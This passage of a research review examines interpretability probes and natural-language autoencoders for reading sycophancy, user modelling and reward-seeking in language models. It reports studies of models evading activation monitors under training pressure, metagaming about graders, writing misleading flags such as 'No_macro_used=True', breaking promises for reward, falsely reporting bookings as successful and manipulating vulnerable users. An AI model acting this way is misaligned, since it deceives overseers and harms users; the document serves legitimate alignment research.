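A developer who finds a sycophancy direction may want to train the model not to use it, and then keep using the same direction as a monitor. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, tested whether both are possible. They trained OLMo 3 7B on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. This ordinarily makes the model more sycophantic, although a language-model judge found sycophancy in fewer than 1% of the pairs. To prevent the increase, they added a penalty:

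penalty = average of [(∇s·v)(z·v)]²

Here z is the activation vector, v is the sycophancy direction and s is how strongly the model favours the preferred answer over the rejected one. The term z·v measures how much sycophancy the activations express along v, and ∇s·v measures how much s would change if z moved along v. If z·v = 2 and ∇s·v = 0.5, the penalty is 1.

Training can bring the penalty to zero by making ∇s·v zero, so that the preference no longer depends on sycophancy. It can also do so by making z·v zero, but the model may have moved the same information to another direction. A monitor that reads v would then detect no sycophancy even if the model were still sycophantic.

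In this experiment, the penalty kept sycophancy close to its earlier level and preserved nearly all the gains on other benchmarks. The original direction still worked as a monitor, but its AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931. A newly trained linear probe scored 1.0 throughout.

The monitor can become much less accurate if training can lower its score by changing the activations directly. When Fel and colleagues tried this with a probe that detected a model opening a forbidden file, the probe's accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.57, close to chance. When they instead subtracted the score from the reward, without letting training adjust the activations through the score, accuracy stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. In a longer experiment on harmful answers, the original probe's AUROC fell to 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones.

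In each case, a new linear probe recovered most or all of the signal, so the information was still there. But training a new probe requires freshly labelled examples from the changed model. A developer who kept using the old probe could take its low readings as proof that the training had worked.

### What a sycophancy direction describes

The labels in these studies mostly record what the model did, not what the user believed. In the experiments on giving in, every user challenges the model, so a user who thinks the answer is 5 appears in both the cases where the model retreats and those where it doesn't. Subtracting one group's average from the other's removes most of what the model represents about that belief. The remaining difference describes the reply, which the model had already written in the successful studies. Fel and colleagues had a language model describe the tokens that most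 activated their sycophancy direction. The descriptions mentioned agreement only in the first eight layers, where the direction responded to the opening words of the replies used to compute it.

The user's words still influence the reply, but this influence may not be specific to users. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) attributed the same wrong answers to users, strangers, experts and reference works. Four frontier models followed the user more often than a stranger, but followed apparently reliable sources more often than either. Telling the models that only a private grader would see their answers made little difference. This is evidence against the idea that they agree to win the reader's approval, though training on approval could still have produced the tendency.

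The researchers then zeroed 1,000 weights that supported sycophantic answers in each of two smaller models. The models gave in to users less often, but they also became less willing to accept correct information from experts and tools. When the researchers selected weights again using only examples with reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 were the same, compared with 70% to 85% when they repeated the original selection with new examples of sycophancy. Sycophantic agreement therefore seems to depend partly on a general tendency to adopt claims found in the conversation.

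A sycophancy direction thus mainly describes the model's answer and is a poor guide to the model's representation of the user's beliefs. To probe for that representation, a researcher would have to vary the user's belief while keeping the model's answer the same. For the problem 18 − 12, one user could write "I think it's 5 and my sister thinks it's 6", and another "I think it's 6 and my sister thinks it's 5", with the model answering 6 to both. The two messages contain the same words, so a probe could not tell them apart by counting words. If the probe identified the user's belief in many such pairs, the researcher could edit the model's activations to change the probe's output from 6 to 5 and see whether the model becomes more likely to agree that the answer is 5.

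## Observations of frontier models that respond to who is asking

Most of the probing studies so far used open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Outside researchers cannot record activations from large commercial models such as Claude or GPT, because the companies keep the weights private. These researchers can only vary the information a model has about its user and compare the answers. The companies can also examine their own models' internals, and Anthropic has published some of its findings.

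### 280 users in Claude Code

A commercial model often doesn't have to guess who its user is. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, puts the email address of the user's account into the model's context. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *User awareness in frontier models*, used this to test whether Claude treats particular people differently. They created 280 user identities in four groups of 70:

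- prominent people in AI, 23 of them safety researchers
- unknown people with invented identities but the same employers
- celebrities outside AI, such as actors and athletes
- ordinary Americans from a synthetic sample of the population

Each identity had an email address, a folder named after the user and a memory file with the user's name and job or employer. The unknown colleagues show how much the employer matters without a famous name, and the celebrities show whether fame alone has an effect. Claude could connect many of the names to real people. When famous users asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 what it knew about them, it named specific achievements in 61% to 71% of cases.

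None of the four tasks involved the user's identity. In the first, Claude read a dilemma, such as whether an agent handing out food vouchers should give one to a starving person who isn't on the list. It answered yes or no, then said how confident it was that it would really act that way. In the second, it estimated its chance of solving a very hard exam question. In the third, it graded a chatbot's answer from 1 to 10. In the fourth, it responded to requests that might or might not be harmful, such as how to create a convincing hoax for educational purposes. The items, about 100 per task, were the same for every identity. Sonnet 4.6 did the grading task, and Sonnet 5 did the other three.

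When the user was a prominent AI figure rather than an ordinary user, Claude's confidence in its own predicted actions was 1.4 percentage points lower, its estimated chance of solving the exam questions was 1.5 points lower, and its grades were 0.11 points lower out of 10. Claude refused borderline requests from prominent figures about as often as anyone else's. The shifts were in the same direction but smaller for unknown people with the same employers.

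The largest shifts were for particular people. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence fell by 5.0 points, and the share of trials in which it reasoned before answering rose by 25 percentage points. Zhong and colleagues estimate that real differences between ordinary users have a standard deviation of 0.44 points and that sampling noise adds 0.45. The combined standard deviation is √(0.44² + 0.45²) ≈ 0.63 points, so the drop in confidence for Askell is about eight standard deviations.

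The results on suspicion are less certain. Claude was 7.3 points less likely to treat Askell's borderline requests as suspicious, and 14 points more likely to do so for the linguist Emily Bender, but this measure also varies among ordinary users, with a standard deviation of about 3 points. Askell's figure is an average over two email addresses. Her published address lowered suspicion by 11 points, while one constructed from her name and employer lowered it by 3.3, little more than the normal variation.

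Zhong and colleagues used a pilot to choose models and tasks. They kept the tasks on which identity seemed to matter and dropped others, such as judging whether a transcript contained cheating, so the results don't show how common these shifts are. Most of the dropped tasks had clear-cut answers. Similarly, three of four detailed marking schemes closed the gap in Claude's grades, whereas telling it to grade objectively only narrowed the gap. Identity may therefore matter most when the model has no firm standard to apply.

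### One researcher and 24 models

To see whether the effect was specific to Claude Sonnet, Zhong and colleagues repeated two of the tasks on 24 models from six families, including GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. They compared Askell with two invented people, each shown with either an Anthropic or a Gmail address. With Askell as the user, 22 models stated lower confidence than they did with the Gmail users, and the difference was significant for 16 of them. Either 21 or 22 models also gave lower grades, depending on how the researchers presented the answer. No model shifted significantly in the other direction, and newer models didn't consistently show larger or smaller effects.

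Repeating three tasks with all 280 identities on GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, produced similar average shifts but a different ranking of people. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had the largest overall effect, and Askell came 45th. "Angel Diaz", an invented person with an address at the safety organisation Redwood Research, came second. GLM-5.2 cannot have recognised an invented person, so either the employer's name was enough to produce the effect or the high rank was partly luck.

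### Effects that the reasoning doesn't mention

Developers can monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. Zhong and colleagues had another language model search this reasoning for references to the user's identity, concentrating on the identities with the most extreme shifts. It found such references in only 118 of 14,066 trials (0.84%) and suspicions of being tested in 1.5%. For the Sonnet models, the researchers could read only summaries of the reasoning, which may have omitted some references.

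They avoided this problem for the confidence task by repeating it with reasoning switched off.

| User | Shift in confidence with reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent AI figures, constructed addresses | −1.34 | −1.07 |
| Prominent AI figures, published addresses | −1.52 | −1.26 |
| Askell, constructed address | −5.49 | −5.02 |
| Askell, published address | −4.53 | −4.84 |
| Unknown people with a stated job testing AI alignment | −3.82 | −1.70 |

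The effect of a stated job fell by more than half when Claude answered without reasoning, and Claude had mentioned the user far more often in the stated-job condition. Most of the effect of a recognised name remained without reasoning, so written reasoning cannot be the main cause of that effect.

References to the user have also become rarer in most model families. In the comparison of 24 models, GLM-4.6 referred to the user's identity in 64% of its reasoning and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%, while the latest GPT and Claude models did so in less than 3%. Gemini 3.5 Flash is an exception at 63%. The researchers found a similar decline in references to being tested, but this may depend on the task. In its own assessment, Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more than earlier models did.

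These results strengthen the case for reading activations. When a name changes a model's answer but the model writes nothing about it, a monitor that reads the reasoning can't detect the effect. The activations must still differ, because the name can only affect the answer through them.

It is unclear why Askell's name lowers Claude's confidence. Fame alone doesn't explain it, because celebrities outside AI had almost no effect. Claude may recognise Askell as an expert on its behaviour and become more cautious, or it may treat her name as a sign that it is being tested. The name may also simply make modest wording more likely, because texts that mention her often discuss the limits of models' self-knowledge, just as "Ashley" might make education projects more likely without any estimate of the user's gender. All three explanations predict lower confidence, so more behavioural data of this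 kind cannot distinguish between them. That would require access to the activations and a removal test like the one on film recommendations, applied to a representation such as "the user is an AI researcher".

### Natural language autoencoders

Anthropic has such access to Claude. Its study of emotion vectors used directions chosen in advance, but a newer method doesn't require researchers to decide what to look for. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two models together. The *verbalizer* receives the activation from a single token and describes it in a few short paragraphs. The *reconstructor* tries to rebuild the activation from this description alone. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.

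The measure of accuracy is the share of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h is the original activation, ĥ is its reconstruction and h̄ is the average activation. If the average squared distance from the activations is 4 to h̄ and 1 to their reconstructions, the FVE is 0.75. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8.

The decoders for open models needed training questions with known answers. An autoencoder needs no such labels, because its training target is the activation itself. A decoder given the question "Does the model think the user is Russian?" can guess from the wording. The autoencoder's verbalizer receives no question, so it can't have picked up a mention of Russian that way.

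The formula doesn't require the descriptions to be readable or true. Both models start as copies of the model under study, and when the researchers trained them directly, the verbalizer produced nonsense. So they first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had instructed to describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a text. The descriptions therefore sound like accounts of a model's thoughts partly because the first training examples did.

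### What the descriptions revealed about users

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions include traits of the user that the context implies, such as gender and occupation. They evaluated the autoencoders on five tests where they could predict what an activation should contain, and a language model graded whether the descriptions contained this information. Scores rose during training, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification test, for example, the Opus 4.6 autoencoder went from 83% to 86%. The researchers note that a language model with the full text would probably do well on all five tests. The scores help compare autoencoders, but they don't show that the verbalizer found anything that couldn't be inferred from the text.

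Their most striking case concerns a mistaken representation of a user. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one conversation, it replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The descriptions had referred to a Russian-speaking user long before the reply, and the word "Russian" appeared in them before the message reached "vodka". The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the language of the coming reply and hardly any other foreign language.

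This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. Such examples would teach a model to look for signs of a user's native language and to prepare an answer in that language. The activations might therefore represent the upcoming Russian text as well as, or instead of, a Russian user. A researcher could separate these by editing only the description of the user and checking which language the model writes.

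Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, compared the descriptions with the model's own answers about a writer. They used blog posts by people in three age groups and English essays by people with nine native languages, excluding texts that gave the answer away. Qwen3-8B guessed the writer's age or native language from either the text or descriptions of its activations at a few points in the text. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 question wordings tested. The descriptions can therefore reveal information that a model doesn't report when asked, as Choi and colleagues had found for gender with their decoder.

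Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen with only the text, so the text contained information that a more capable model could use. Age was the hardest attribute for Opus too. Age was also one of two tests on which the autoencoders didn't improve after the first fifth of their training or with any of several changes to the method. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that Qwen's activations may contain little information about age. The tests also used existing texts, and a model might represent the writer of a text differently from a person who is talking to it.

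### Errors in the descriptions

Verbalizers often invent details. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), one description of a rhyme about a carrot quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket", which were not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims remained common throughout training. General themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. But they could only check claims about the text, and there is no direct way to check a claim about the model's view of its user, such as that it took the user to be a nurse.

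A good reconstruction doesn't establish that the specific claims in a description are correct. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed one claim at a time in descriptions from a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. Suppose a description says that a nurse is asking about night shifts. If changing "nurse" to "teacher" makes no difference, the reconstruction is no evidence for "nurse". Changing the claim made a noticeable difference for only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. The true share is probably higher, because the test also missed most cases of a topic known to be in the activations. Even so, the reconstruction score mainly reflected the gist of the text.

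Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object more generally that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. For example, if a verbalizer always wrote "angry user" when the user was in a hurry, the reconstructor could learn to rebuild the "hurry" activation from the word "angry". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions and translating them into French, which reduced the FVE only slightly. But this test cannot detect a mistake that survives paraphrase, as this one would if "angry user" became "furious user".

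Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by having Opus reward accurate statements during a short final stage of training. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. Opus checked the statements only against the text and its likely continuations, so this training doesn't make claims about the model's beliefs any more reliable.

Even a correct description may not explain an answer. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether tools that read activations, including these autoencoders, help predict which changes to a prompt will change a model's behaviour. None did better than a predictor given only the conversation. When a change did affect behaviour, the descriptions stated a cause only 0.6% of the time. So an accurate description reading "AI safety researcher" while Claude answered Askell wouldn't show that her profession lowered its confidence.

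### The user and the grader

Askell is an unusual user because she also helps decide how Claude should behave. A model's answer to her could depend on what it infers about her as a user or on what it expects from someone who judges its answers. In most conversations, the user and the judge are different people. The *user* sends the message and receives the answer. A *grader* is the person or program whose score determines what training reinforces, and an *evaluator* runs tests to find out how the model behaves. A model may respond to any of the three, even when no grader is present.

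Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give an example in which the user's request conflicts with the grader's reward. A user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the descriptions of its activations did. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and steered the model with the difference. This made it give odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector did. The result is good evidence that the reward information affected the answer, although the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and didn't recur in Anthropic's public service.

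In another experiment, the researchers knew the model's motive because an earlier team had trained it into a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. That model did whatever it believed *reward models*, the programs that score answers during training, would rate highly. It put chocolate in recipes, whether or not the user wanted any, and avoided recommending doctors. The descriptions sometimes identified such behaviour as exploiting known biases of reward models. Anthropic reports that automated investigators discovered the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts when they used the descriptions, compared with less than 3% when they used other tools. But the verbalizer had started as a copy of the trained model, so some descriptions may have come from what it had already learned about these biases.

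### Metagaming

Models also reason about graders that nobody has mentioned. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) defines *metagaming* as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario the model is in. For example, a model given an impossible programming task considered whether hidden tests would catch its workaround. In another scenario, a model decided what to tell a safety board based on which answer would earn the most reward, and wrote, "But we only care about grade for this conversation."

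The researchers tracked this reasoning through part of the training of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. It became more common in tests of both ability and alignment. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in one scenario metagaming rose while the reasoning's length stayed about the same. The model also increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be judging it, so a search for "grader" would miss many cases.

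Later training to make the model behave well did not reliably stop it from writing down thoughts about the grader. The rate fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% in the impossible programming task, but it fell from 54.9% to 2.7% in a scenario about falsifying records, where bad behaviour also fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI cannot yet tell whether the model now behaves well for good reasons or has stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. Written thoughts of this kind are rare in ordinary use, appearing in about 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns in one sample.

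There is some evidence that models can have such thoughts without writing them down. When Claude Mythos Preview used a macro in a training task that prohibited them, it added a variable called "No_macro_used=True" to its program. Its written output contained nothing about a grader, but the descriptions of its activations referred to misleading a grader.

OpenAI points out that a model could pass alignment training by reasoning about what the training rewards instead of what benefits the user. This makes it harder to read user approval from activations. Raters and reward models often stand in for users during training, so an answer that would please the user usually scores well too. A probe trained on such examples to detect whether the user will like an answer could equally have learned to detect whether the answer will score well. The private-grader test by Shapira and colleagues has the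 same ambiguity, because a model that had learned to answer for a grader might be just as sycophantic in that test.

When the user and a grader favour different answers, a model that is trying to please the grader can appear to be concerned for the user. Suppose a user with a weak business plan hopes for praise, but the model expects a grader to penalise flattery, so it criticises the plan. A probe correctly shows that the model expects the user to be unhappy with the answer. A researcher who considered only the user's approval and welfare might conclude that the model was protecting the user's savings, when it was only trying to get a better score.

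## Whether a reading can separate welfare from approval

A caring assistant and a manipulative one need much of the same knowledge about their user. For the user with the weak business plan, a caring assistant has to predict what will happen to the user's savings, but also how the user will react to criticism, because people often ignore advice that offends them. A manipulative assistant that seeks praise has to predict the user's reaction to choose its flattery, and may also have to predict what will happen to the savings to know which facts to leave out. Finding either estimate in a model's representations would therefore be consistent with both kinds of assistant. They differ in which estimate they base their answers on.

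The same knowledge can help or harm a user even within one model. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied assistants that advise a company's customers. In one example, an airline customer said money was extremely tight and asked whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. The assistant recommended the refund in all 20 samples. When the company's hidden instructions were to promote the voucher, the assistant recommended it, "considering how tight things are right now". A probe would presumably have detected in both cases that the customer was short of money.

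Of the 15 models tested, 14 promoted the company's choice when told to. The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, did so in at most 2.1% of replies. Across the nine open models, the instructions also made replies more likely to use the customer's situation as leverage. This increase was 10.4 percentage points larger for customers who said money was tight than for those who said it wasn't an issue.

An estimate of the user's welfare could also be easy to read from the model but have little influence on its answers, like the traces of applicants' race in the mortgage study. Similarly, in *Advising or Convincing?* (2026), a linear probe identified with 88% accuracy (against a baseline of 53%) which side of a policy question the model Ministral favoured, although the model's answers almost always followed the user's opinion.

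*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) sets three requirements for a representation of a model's preferences. It must predict the model's choices, change when the preferences change, and alter the choices when researchers steer along it. These requirements are also sensible for estimates of a user's welfare and approval, but in ordinary conversations an approval estimate could meet all three and be mistaken for a welfare estimate, because the two usually favour the same answer.

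### When the two labels nearly always agree

Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 conversations and labels each answer by whether it was good for the user. Users approved of the good answers and disapproved of the bad ones in 950 conversations, and did the opposite in the other 50. A probe that reads only approval would match the welfare labels 95% of the time, but it would be wrong in all 50 conversations that could distinguish welfare from approval.

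A probe that really reads welfare, but makes mistakes in 10% of cases of every kind, would look worse.

| What the probe reads | Right when labels agree (of 950) | Right when they conflict (of 50) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval only | 950 | 0 | 95% |
| Welfare, with 10% errors | 855 | 45 | 90% |

A researcher who chose by overall accuracy would pick the wrong probe. Collecting more conversations of the same kind would not help, because welfare and approval would conflict in the same share of them. If the four combinations of good or bad for the user and liked or disliked by the user were equally common, the approval probe would score 50% at predicting welfare, no better than guessing.

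Real conversations may contain few clear conflicts between welfare and approval. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated classifier to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for answers that could distort users' beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But in a separate set of rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up at a higher rate than the baseline when the potential for such harm was moderate or severe. The classifier measured the potential for harm and usually could not show what happened afterwards. Even so, using thumbs-up ratings as welfare labels would probably mislabel many of these cases.

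### A test that crosses welfare with approval

Researchers can write conversations in which welfare and approval vary independently. Suppose users ask whether to put their savings into a café, and half have sound plans while half have weak ones. In each group, half the users hope for encouragement, and the other half, under pressure from their families, hope for a reason to back out. Encouragement is then good only for users with sound plans and pleases only those who hope for it.

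A classifier that sees only the words should do no better than chance on either question. The plan's quality could depend on a single digit, like the danger in the Tylenol example. A café that earns £3,000 a month before rent can afford a rent of £900 but not £9,000. Other plans would have earnings high enough to afford £9,000, so the rent alone wouldn't predict whether a plan is good. Users could express their hopes in sentences such as "My sister says I should do it, and I'd love to prove her wrong". Changing "should" to "shouldn't" reverses the user's hope, and so does changing "wrong" to "right", so none of these words predicts the hope alone.

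The researchers would then train one probe for welfare and another for approval. Each probe's output should change with its own target and not with the other's, including on new subjects such as health or friendship. A probe that works only on cafés may have learned to detect high rent instead.

Next, they would record how often the model encourages users in each of the four situations. They would then edit the welfare estimate while leaving the text and the approval estimate unchanged, and afterward edit the approval estimate while leaving the text and the welfare estimate unchanged. They could find a direction for the welfare edit by averaging differences in activations, as in the film study, but between conversations that differ only in whether the plan is sound.

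Here is how the test would work for two imaginary policies, with all figures invented for illustration. Let W be 1 if encouragement is good for the user and −1 if it is bad, and let A be 1 if the user would like it and −1 if not. Each policy encourages the user with

log-odds = aW + bA

where a and b measure how much its choice depends on each estimate. The "adviser" has a = 2 and b = 0.25, and the "pleaser" has a = 0.25 and b = 2. For a weak plan and a hopeful user, the adviser's log-odds are −2 + 0.25 = −1.75, or a probability of about 15%.

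| Plan | User hopes for | Adviser encourages | Pleaser encourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Encouragement | 90% | 90% |
| Sound | A reason to back out | 85% | 15% |
| Weak | Encouragement | 15% | 85% |
| Weak | A reason to back out | 10% | 10% |

In the top and bottom rows, where welfare and approval agree, the two policies behave identically.

The next table shows the effect of each edit for the user who has a weak plan and hopes for encouragement. The conversation stays the same.

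| Edit to the activations | Adviser encourages | Pleaser encourages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 85% |
| Welfare estimate changed from bad to good | 90% | 90% |
| Approval estimate changed from like to dislike | 10% | 10% |

Changing the welfare estimate moves the adviser by 75 points and the pleaser by 5, and these two figures are swapped when the approval estimate is changed instead.

The two policies give different answers in the middle rows of the first table, but the edits are still needed. Another policy could give the adviser's answers for a different reason, such as a fixed rule of criticising any business whose rent exceeds its earnings, and editing the welfare estimate would not change that policy's answers. The same edit would change the answers of a model that used its welfare estimate only to predict a grader's score, so the researchers would also have to hold the expected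 score fixed.

Approval needs the same care, because a farsighted pleaser would consider welfare. A user who loses their savings may later give the assistant a bad rating. If the approval estimate includes that later rating, changing the welfare estimate will also change the approval estimate, unless the researchers prevent it. Suppose a user has a weak plan and hopes for a reason to back out, and the pleaser encourages them 10% of the time. An edit that changed only the welfare estimate would raise this to 15%. If the edit also moved the approval estimate, A, from −1 to 0, the rate would rise to 56%, and the pleaser would appear to care a good deal about the user's welfare.

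The researchers can check for such leaks by reading both estimates after every edit. An edit with no effect is less informative, since the model may hold a second copy of the estimate, as in the removal experiments described earlier.

### The closest existing studies

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run this test in full. The closest is *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), which set up conflicts between the preferences of a grader, users and a developer and measured which ones a model followed.

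To do this, they trained copies of a model on synthetic documents such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents stated that graders prefer one style of Python code and users prefer another. For a second copy, the preferences were the other way round. The measure is the difference between how often the two copies use a given style:

gap = R(grader prefers it, users prefer the alternative) − R(users prefer it, grader prefers the alternative)

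A positive gap means that the model favours the grader. The method was tested on three models, each trained to please a known party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the model trained to please the grader favoured the grader over users by 81 percentage points. The method usually identified the right party in the other models too. On three of the four sets of tasks, however, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader, perhaps because its training had worked least well.

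An earlier version of the method, which changed only one party's preference, failed. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that EU law required a certain style, inferred that the leadership would want to comply, and adopted the style. Højmark and colleagues call this *belief transfer*. The same could happen with welfare and approval, since a model that learns users like an answer may reasonably infer that the answer is good for them. To separate the two, researchers have to use cases where they conflict.

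The study also found that a model's dependence on the grader can grow during training. A late version of OpenAI's o3, from before any safety training, had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool. When its documents stated that the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty, it broke the promise 87% of the time. When the preferences were reversed, it broke the promise 9% of the time. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

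These experiments did not compare approval with welfare. The users' preferences concerned coding style, which has little to do with how well their lives go. The researchers also changed the models' beliefs by further training, without locating the beliefs in the activations. As an example of intervening on activations, Højmark and colleagues point to Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5, in which steering against a representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. Repeating this with representations of the user's welfare and approval would be a large part of the crossed test.

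*Value Leakage* (2026) did consider user welfare, in a study of whether models' own preferences affect which activities they select. It asked each model how much it preferred each activity and how good the activity would be for the user. Both scores correlated with the model's selections. The model's own preferences usually explained its selections better, but for Claude Opus 4.8 at a high reasoning setting, welfare had the larger *partial correlation*, the correlation left after accounting for the other score. Because the two scores were strongly correlated, the study could not rule out that the models were selecting what they thought best for the user. Testing activities on which the scores differ would give a clearer answer. A crossed test may therefore need to include the model's own preferences as another factor.

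Real people can also approve of a model that does not improve their welfare. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, steered Llama-3.1-70B to be more or less inclined to form a relationship with its user. They randomly assigned 2,028 people in the UK to versions of the model and asked them to talk to their version every weekday for four weeks. On scales from 0 to 100, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the relationship-avoiding ones, but no more helpful. They also felt sadder when the conversations ended. Four weeks of conversations had no discernible benefit for their psychological and social health.

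The advantage in how engaging users found the model shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth, so a single early rating would have overstated even their later approval. The steering direction controls how the model behaves and doesn't represent a prediction of what the user will like. The trial therefore shows that researchers can measure approval and welfare separately, but it doesn't show which of them guides a model's behavior.

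### What training on user reactions produces

Training a model on its users' reactions directly rewards it for depending on their approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the consequences by further training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In a therapy-like setting, users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Some gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged them, while others preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users and give the others sound advice.

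This setting covers the two cases of the crossed test in which encouragement is bad for the user's welfare. Approval differs between the two, and the model's answers followed approval. This is good evidence that the policy does not simply act on the user's welfare, but weaker evidence that the model estimates approval. The susceptible users' descriptions implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, so the model could have learned to encourage anyone who fitted such a description. The effect reportedly remained when the model wasn't told that these users were gullible, but other cues could have had the same effect. The study did not examine activations.

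An auditor could easily miss this behaviour. With 2% of users susceptible, the model would on average behave properly with 98 of 100 randomly chosen users, and its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no different from before the training.

When a model wrote out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. A decoder applied to such a model might accurately detect that it was thinking about the user's well-being, but this would not show whether those thoughts affected the advice or only justified it.

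Attempts to prevent the manipulation sometimes changed its form. In another setting, the chatbot had to book a ticket with a faulty tool, and it learned to tell users falsely that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, it stopped lying but started talking users out of booking. A crossed test limited to false statements would have missed the new behaviour.

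In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained a reward model to predict when users of the company's chatbot would give an answer a heart emoji, or "love" reaction. They then used this reward to train a language model, varying its weight relative to the rewards for helpfulness and safety.

| Weight on "love" | Change in love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
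|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase was from a very low rate, about 1 in 1,000 messages, to 1.28 in 1,000. The largest gains came in emotional uses such as role play, relationship support and companionship. The reward model also tended to penalise justified refusals, because people rarely love a refusal. These results suggest that approval conflicts with other goals, but the study did not measure users' welfare, and its helpfulness score came from a model trained on annotators' judgements.

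The increase in goodbyes could have arisen without the model predicting how anyone would react, because training had reinforced the word. Messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to receive a heart, probably because people tend to react at the end of a pleasant conversation. The most strongly trained version sometimes said goodbye over and over to users who were typing gibberish. In the crossed test, a policy that had learned only this kind of habit might have values of a and b close to zero. A researcher who assumed that every policy must act on either welfare or approval would misclassify it.

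### Calibrating the test on planted objectives

The difference between a habit and an aim to please is central to *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. They define an *X-sycophantic* model as one that acts in ways it believes X prefers, where X could be the user or a reward model. Unlike a model that only repeats what training reinforced, an X-sycophantic model will act on a new preference once it learns that X has it.

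The researchers used this difference to check that they had planted the intended objective in the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that put chocolate in recipes. The model learned about 52 invented biases of reward models from synthetic documents, and the researchers trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also began to exploit the other five, and new ones described in news articles in its prompt. This is much better evidence that the model aims to please reward models than its use of chocolate alone.

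In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), four teams investigated a model without knowing its objective. The three with access to its weights and training data discovered it, in one case after a single researcher had worked for 90 minutes. The fourth could only chat with the model and failed. The paper illustrates the problem with King Lear, who divided his kingdom according to how much his daughters said they loved him, although they knew he was evaluating them.

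The successful teams all found documents in the training data that described the biases. An ordinary model's training data would probably not contain such explicit descriptions of a motive, so their success doesn't show that auditors could discover one that had developed gradually from millions of ratings. Still, planted objectives are a good way to calibrate the crossed test. One group of researchers could train one model to act on its users' welfare, another to seek their approval and a third to repeat pleasing phrases out of habit. A second group would then try to work out which was which. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, have released a model with the original planted objective for others to practise on.

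*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider set of 14 planted behaviours across 56 models, including flattery, emotional bonding and deference to users. An automated investigator identified the planted behaviour in 35.5% of attempts when it could only chat with the models, and in 58.0% when it had a tool that gave them many different texts to complete. Tools that read or changed activations helped mainly with models trained on documents describing the behaviour, and much less with those trained on example conversations. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) also finds that the results of interpretability methods depend strongly on how researchers planted the behaviour.

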